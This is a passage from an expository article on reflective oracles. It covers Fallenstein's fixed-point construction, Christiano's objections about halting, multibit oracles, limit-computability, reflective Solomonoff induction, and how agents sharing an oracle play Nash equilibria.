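To prove that the graph is closed, suppose that oracles O₁, O₂, … approach O, that O′₁, O′₂, … approach O′, and that each O′ₙ reflects Oₙ. We must show that O′ reflects O. If P(M, O) is below p for a query M, and P(M, Oₙ) is also below p from some n onwards, then O′ₙ(M, p) is 0 from that n onwards, so its limit O′(M, p) is also 0. The same argument works when P(M, O) is above p, and entries for programs that are not queries are always 0. It remains to show that a small enough change to the oracle makes only a small change to the probability that M outputs 1.

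This needs an argument because M may call the oracle on any of infinitely many pairs. Since M halts with probability 1, it very probably halts within some fixed number of steps, T. In T steps it can flip only finitely many coins and receive only finitely many answers, so the run can go only finitely many ways. P(M, O) therefore depends, up to a small error, on only finitely many entries of the table.

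Suppose P(M, O) is 0.2 and p is 0.3, and M halts within 100 steps with probability above 0.95 when run with O. From some n onwards, Oₙ and O differ by less than 0.0005 on every entry that M could use in those 100 steps. We can run M with both oracles, using the same coin flips. For each oracle call, we draw one random number between 0 and 1, and each oracle answers "true" if the number is below its own entry. The answers differ only if the number falls between the two entries, which happens with probability below 0.0005. M makes at most 100 calls, so the probability that any answer differs is below 0.05. The probability that M fails to halt in time with O is also below 0.05. So with probability above 0.9, both runs halt within 100 steps and give the same output. P(M, Oₙ) is therefore below 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, as required. In general, Fallenstein allows each of the two errors to be half the gap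 between P(M, O) and p.

The argument fails for programs that might not halt. For example, a program might repeat one oracle call until the answer is "true", and then output 1. If the probability of "true" is 1/n, the program outputs 1 with probability 1, however large n is. In the limit, the probability of "true" is 0, and the program never outputs anything. The probability that it outputs 1 therefore jumps from 1 to 0 in the limit, just as the truth of "θ(φ, ψ) is not 0" changed abruptly. Fallenstein's definition excludes this program because it loops forever with any oracle that always answers "false".

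### What carries over from θ

The two constructions correspond closely. For a query M and a threshold p, let φ be "M outputs 1 with probability below p" and ψ be "M outputs 1 with probability above p". These cannot both be true, and both are open by the halting argument, so the rule for θ(φ, ψ) is the same as the rule for O(M, p).

| Part of the proof | Truth predicate θ | Oracle O |
|---|---|---|
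| What an entry is about | two sentences | a program and a threshold |
| Condition for a query | the sentences are disjoint and open | the program halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, whatever the oracle |
| Compactness | Tychonoff's theorem | the same |
| Closed graph | follows directly from openness | follows from halting |
| Fixed point | Kakutani's theorem in infinite dimensions | the same |

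Fallenstein also carries over the stronger theorem, which lets one fix some entries in advance, and again uses it to show that for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play that equilibrium.

Defining P(M, O) requires no model of set theory, and therefore no large cardinal, because it is the probability that a random process ends in a certain way. An agent could use θ to settle the continuum hypothesis, but it cannot use the oracle to do so, because the oracle answers only questions about programs. The agent does not need to settle the hypothesis to choose between actions.

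The proof still requires the product topology and the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which programmers don't usually learn. One reader thought the post was about halfway between the original and something an interested amateur with a computer science background would understand, and suggested writing for ordinary programmers. Fallenstein agreed that more explanation would help, but prioritized getting the ideas out while their main application, the variant of AIXI, was still unfinished.

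## Where the versions part, and what later work shows

The oracle covers less than θ does. Readers of the new post also questioned its decisions to require that programs halt and to make repeated oracle calls independent.

### Sentences or programs

In his comment on Fallenstein's 2014 post, Christiano asked whether the more mathematical approach had big advantages. θ does cover more than the oracle, since it settles every sentence of ordinary set theory. But Fallenstein did not defend θ on those grounds, and expected the oracle to be enough for every application being considered.

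Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle in their August 2015 paper, and all the later work described below uses it too. One advantage of its narrower reach is that, after one more change to the rule, a program can approximate some of these oracles. No program can approximate θ in the same sense, because θ settles every sentence of arithmetic.

### Must every program halt?

Christiano doubted that the oracle had to be limited to programs that halt with probability 1 under every oracle. He remembered the results holding without this restriction, as long as the oracle could answer arbitrarily whenever a program failed to halt.

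His argument uses a simpler oracle with no thresholds. When called on a program M, it returns 1 with the same probability that M outputs 1. Christiano treats each stage of a running program as a program in its own right. Write v(S) for the probability that the oracle returns 1 when called on stage S. If S is about to call the oracle on X, and continues as S₀ or S₁ depending on the answer, then

v(S) = (1 − v(X)) × v(S₀) + v(X) × v(S₁).

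A reflective oracle is a table that satisfies all such equations at once. The right-hand side is continuous, so Christiano needs only Brouwer's theorem that any continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. If a program loops by returning to the same stage, its equation is v(S) = v(S), and any value satisfies it.

Fallenstein replied that exact thresholds still need Kakutani's theorem, because the oracle's probability of answering "true" has to jump from 0 to 1 as M's probability passes p. Agents need this jump to always choose the better action. In the earlier example, where A is worth 0.6 and A′ is worth 0.4, the agent's query outputs 1 with probability 0.6. Christiano's simpler oracle would also return 1 with probability 0.6, so an agent that called it once would take the worse action 40% of the time. More calls would make mistakes rarer, but no fixed number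 would rule them out. As a rule of thumb, Fallenstein said that exact optimality needs Kakutani's theorem but near-optimality needs only Brouwer's.

Christiano was right about halting, though. Fallenstein worked out in the same thread that combining his equations with the threshold rule still gives a fixed point by Kakutani's theorem.

Dropping the requirement meant losing the test for queries, which Fallenstein wanted for the variant of AIXI. Taylor had raised the problem of recognising a query, and Fallenstein showed that doing so requires a double halting oracle, one that solves the halting problem for programs that have an ordinary halting oracle.

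A double halting oracle is enough to decide whether M is a query. M is a query if, for every margin ε, there is a number of steps T within which M outputs 0 or 1 with probability above 1 − ε, whichever oracle it runs with. (A compactness argument shows that one T works for all oracles.) A finite calculation can check this condition for a given ε and T, because M can receive only finitely many answers in T steps. A double halting oracle can then decide whether for every ε there is a T that passes the check.

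The following construction shows that nothing weaker is enough. For any computable test φ(m, n), such as "program R halts on input m within n steps", we can build a program that picks m at random, giving every number a nonzero chance, then searches for an n that passes the test and outputs 1 if it finds one. This program is a query exactly when every m has an n that passes, which in the example means that R halts on every input. (Fallenstein's comment reverses the quantifiers.) An ordinary halting oracle cannot decide in general whether this condition holds.

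Fallenstein was not worried about losing the test, since one could simply give the agents a double halting oracle for ordinary programs as well.

### Filling in the missing probability

The halting requirement caused more trouble when Fallenstein tried to build a simplicity prior, a step towards the variant of AIXI. Sampling from this prior means picking a program at random, with the same weights as in Solomonoff induction, and running it to get an infinite string of bits. To find the probability that the string starts with 0111010, one would call the oracle on a program Q that draws a string from the prior, reads seven bits and outputs 1 if they match. But Q counts as a query only if it halts with every possible oracle, including those that give false answers, and a false answer could lead Q to run a program that loops.

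Fallenstein's way round this had three parts:

- Before using a program H, the sampler tests it by calling the oracle on another program, which picks a random number n and outputs 1 once H has produced n bits. That program is a query only if H is sure to keep producing bits.
- In case the test result is false, the sampler never runs H directly. It gets each bit by repeated halving, and after each oracle call it flips a fair coin to decide whether to stop and output the latest answer. The answers spell out the binary digits of the probability that H's bit is 1. Since the sampler stops at the k-th digit with probability 2^(−k), it outputs 1 with exactly that probability.
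- The sampler cannot keep drawing programs until one passes, because with some oracles none ever would. It draws once and outputs zeros forever if the program fails. Otherwise it outputs a 1 and then H's string, and one has to condition on that first 1. Fallenstein called this part slightly kludgy.

In *Multibit reflective oracles*, posted on 25 January 2015, Fallenstein dropped the requirement and credited the thread with Christiano. The new oracle assigns every program a probability distribution over infinite strings, as if no program ever stopped producing output. Each finite string must get at least the probability that the program really outputs it, and the oracle fills in any missing probability arbitrarily. This makes the problem trivial, because the simplicity prior is then a program that picks another program at random and runs it.

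Appendix B of the August 2015 paper proves the corresponding result for single bits. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise loops, the oracle must answer "true" for thresholds below 0.3 and "false" for thresholds above 0.5. The rule allows any answer for thresholds between the two, which is the range in Christiano's original sketch.

The change affects the program D from the previous section, which calls the oracle on itself with p = 0, loops if the answer is "true" and outputs 1 if it is "false". Under the first rule the oracle always answered "false", even though D always output 1, whereas under the new rule it always answers "true" and D always loops. The answer is no longer wrong, since the oracle may attribute any output to a program that loops. Programs that are not queries also no longer have to get "false", so the main text of the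 paper can define a query as a program that halts with the actual oracle. That definition would have led to a contradiction under the first rule.

### Approximating the oracle

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles of the new kind are limit-computable. This means a program can keep revising its guess for each entry in the table, and the guesses will converge to the right value, although we may never know how close the current guess is.

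No program could have approximated Fallenstein's first oracle in the limit, because that oracle tested whether its input was a query. The test requires a double halting oracle, whereas an ordinary halting oracle can answer any yes-or-no question that a program can settle in the limit. Dropping the test made approximation possible.

Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. An oracle can encode any information in the probabilities it fills in for looping programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, points out that any probability distribution over strings is therefore computable with some reflective oracle.

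### Predictors that belong to their own hypotheses

Ordinary Solomonoff induction is harder to compute than the programs it considers. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that is itself one of the programs it considers. These are all the programs that use a given reflective oracle, with missing probability filled in.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction loses at least one bit at every step in the environment that outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. With the oracle, the hypotheses include a version of this environment that uses the oracle to compare the prediction with 1/2. The predictor's expected total loss can therefore exceed the expected loss from using the environment's true probabilities by at most some constant, say 1,000 bits. Whenever the prediction differs from 1/2, the environment's next bit is certain, but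 the predictor loses more than one bit on it. This happens fewer than 1,000 times on average, so from some point on the predictor gives each bit a probability of exactly 1/2.

Kusum also shows that the predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. The oracle makes those forecasts available, so the hypothesis belongs to the predictor's hypothesis class. Both have the same loss on the odd bits, and the hypothesis has no loss on the even bits. The predictor's total loss on the even bits is therefore finite, and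 the probability it gives to the correct even bit approaches 1.

The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, even one that no program could generate. If it keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the share of 1s among those bits ends up in that range too. (Kusum's theorem gives less weight to predictions near the ends of the range.)

### Players who learn each other's strategies

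Reflective oracles also led to a solution of the grain of truth problem, which is to find initial beliefs that give positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game. But their example of suitable beliefs covered only strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates until a set round or until someone defects, and defects from then on.

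With a reflective oracle, the players' beliefs can cover every strategy that a program with the oracle can follow. Each player models the others by a mixture of all these strategies. The mixture is itself such a strategy, so the oracle can answer questions about it, and at least one best reply to it is also such a strategy.

The 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this to prove a result about agents that don't know the game and may not know that other players exist. These agents use Thompson sampling, which means they draw one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act optimally for it for a while, and then draw again. In any computable game, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of the best reply tends to 1, for every ε above 0. *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage*, a forum post, ranks this as the most serious attack on the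 problem to date, but objects that Thompson sampling gives up much reward before it converges.

The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which concerns Bayesian players who do no extra exploring. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof in August 2025. In repeated Matching Pennies, for instance, players who care mostly about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time, although no Bayesian player needs to randomise.

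This might seem to conflict with a theorem of Foster and Young. If one adds a small random real number to each payoff, players are almost never exactly indifferent between actions, so they don't randomise and cannot learn to predict each other while also responding well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their result doesn't cover payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The players' beliefs also include programs that may loop, and the probabilities the oracle fills in for these can make two actions exactly equal in value.

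### Must repeated calls be independent?

Taylor suggested starting with a finite set of programs that always halt and query the oracle only about each other. She showed that finding an oracle for them amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with one player for each question (M, p). Each player chooses "true" or "false". The payoff for "false" is always p, and the payoff for "true" is the probability that M outputs 1 when the players' choices serve as the oracle's answers. The player therefore chooses "true" if that probability is above p and "false" if it is below, and may mix the two if it equals p, as the oracle's rule requires.

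In Taylor's construction, each player chooses only once, so a program that repeats a question must get the same answer. Fallenstein liked the construction's simplicity but objected that this would undermine the main application. Suppose one player in Matching Pennies picks heads or tails with a single oracle call. If repeated calls always agree, the opponent can make the same call, learn the first player's move and win every time, so the first player's method would no longer be optimal. If the calls are independent, the opponent's call reveals nothing about the result of the first player's call.

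Taylor replied that answers have to agree only within one run of one program. Each player is a separate program that needs one call, so the two can get different answers to the same question. This works if the players run separately, but in Fallenstein's setup a single program simulates the whole world, so both players' calls belong to the same run.

The August 2015 paper keeps the calls independent and recovers Taylor's result by adding players. Suppose there are n questions about programs that each make at most B calls, all using questions from the same list. Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players. The n main players determine the oracle's probabilities. Each main player has B copies, which supply independent answers, and each copy has an auxiliary player that keeps the copy's probability equal to the main player's.

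Let q be the probability that a main player chooses 1 ("true"), and c the probability that its copy does. The copy earns 1 if it matches its auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns 1 if its choice matches the main player's but differs from the copy's, so on average it earns c(1 − q) from choosing 0 and q(1 − c) from choosing 1. If c were greater than q, the auxiliary player would choose 0 and so would the copy. Then c would be 0, which contradicts c > q. The same reasoning rules out c < q, so c = q.

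The program L, for example, calls the oracle on itself with p = 0.3 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Here n and B are both 1, so there are three players. The main player gets 0.3 from choosing 0. If it chooses 1, it gets 1 when the copy chooses 0 and nothing otherwise, which averages 1 − c. The two amounts are equal when c = 0.7, so q is also 0.7, the same probability as before.

Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find an oracle for a finite list of questions of this kind. Fallenstein hoped to use a finite version in a computable variant of AIXI that considers only short, fast programs, but noted that such agents would spend nearly all their computing time on the oracle.

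Theorem 4.1 of the paper makes the connection in the other direction. Suppose n agents each choose between two actions by a single oracle call that compares their expected utilities. The agents' probabilities of choosing each action form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflection rule for those n calls. Agents that share a reflective oracle therefore always play an equilibrium, since such an oracle satisfies the rule for all queries.

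### Which equilibrium the agents play

Many games have several equilibria. In a comment on the 2014 post, cousin_it asked whether bargaining problems such as the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of money and the other accepts or rejects it, would be "outsourced" to the oracle. Fallenstein agreed that the oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play.

Suppose two players each win a dollar if both choose heads or both choose tails. Each player's program calls the oracle to test whether the other chooses heads with probability above 1/2. The oracle can make both choose heads, both choose tails, or both toss fair coins, and nothing in their programs favours any of these outcomes. *MIRIx Stanford report* describes one way to narrow the choice by adding a little noise to the oracle's answers and keeping only the equilibria that one can approach as the noise shrinks to zero.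 This excludes equilibria that depend on nobody making a mistake, but all three equilibria here survive.

The players can coordinate only because they share an oracle. If each had its own oracle, one might be consistent with both players choosing heads and the other with both choosing tails, so the players would never match. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent that predicts its own behavior along with its environment.

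cousin_it also asked about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Fallenstein confirmed that these agents defect when they play it once, and added that this was not meant as a desirable feature. The agents follow causal decision theory, so each holds the other's action fixed when comparing its own options, and defecting always comes out ahead.

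The oracle itself does not force them to defect. Others have since described a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε and otherwise uses the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. When two copies of this program meet, each cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)q, so q = 1. Against an opponent that always defects, the program defects with probability 1 − ε.
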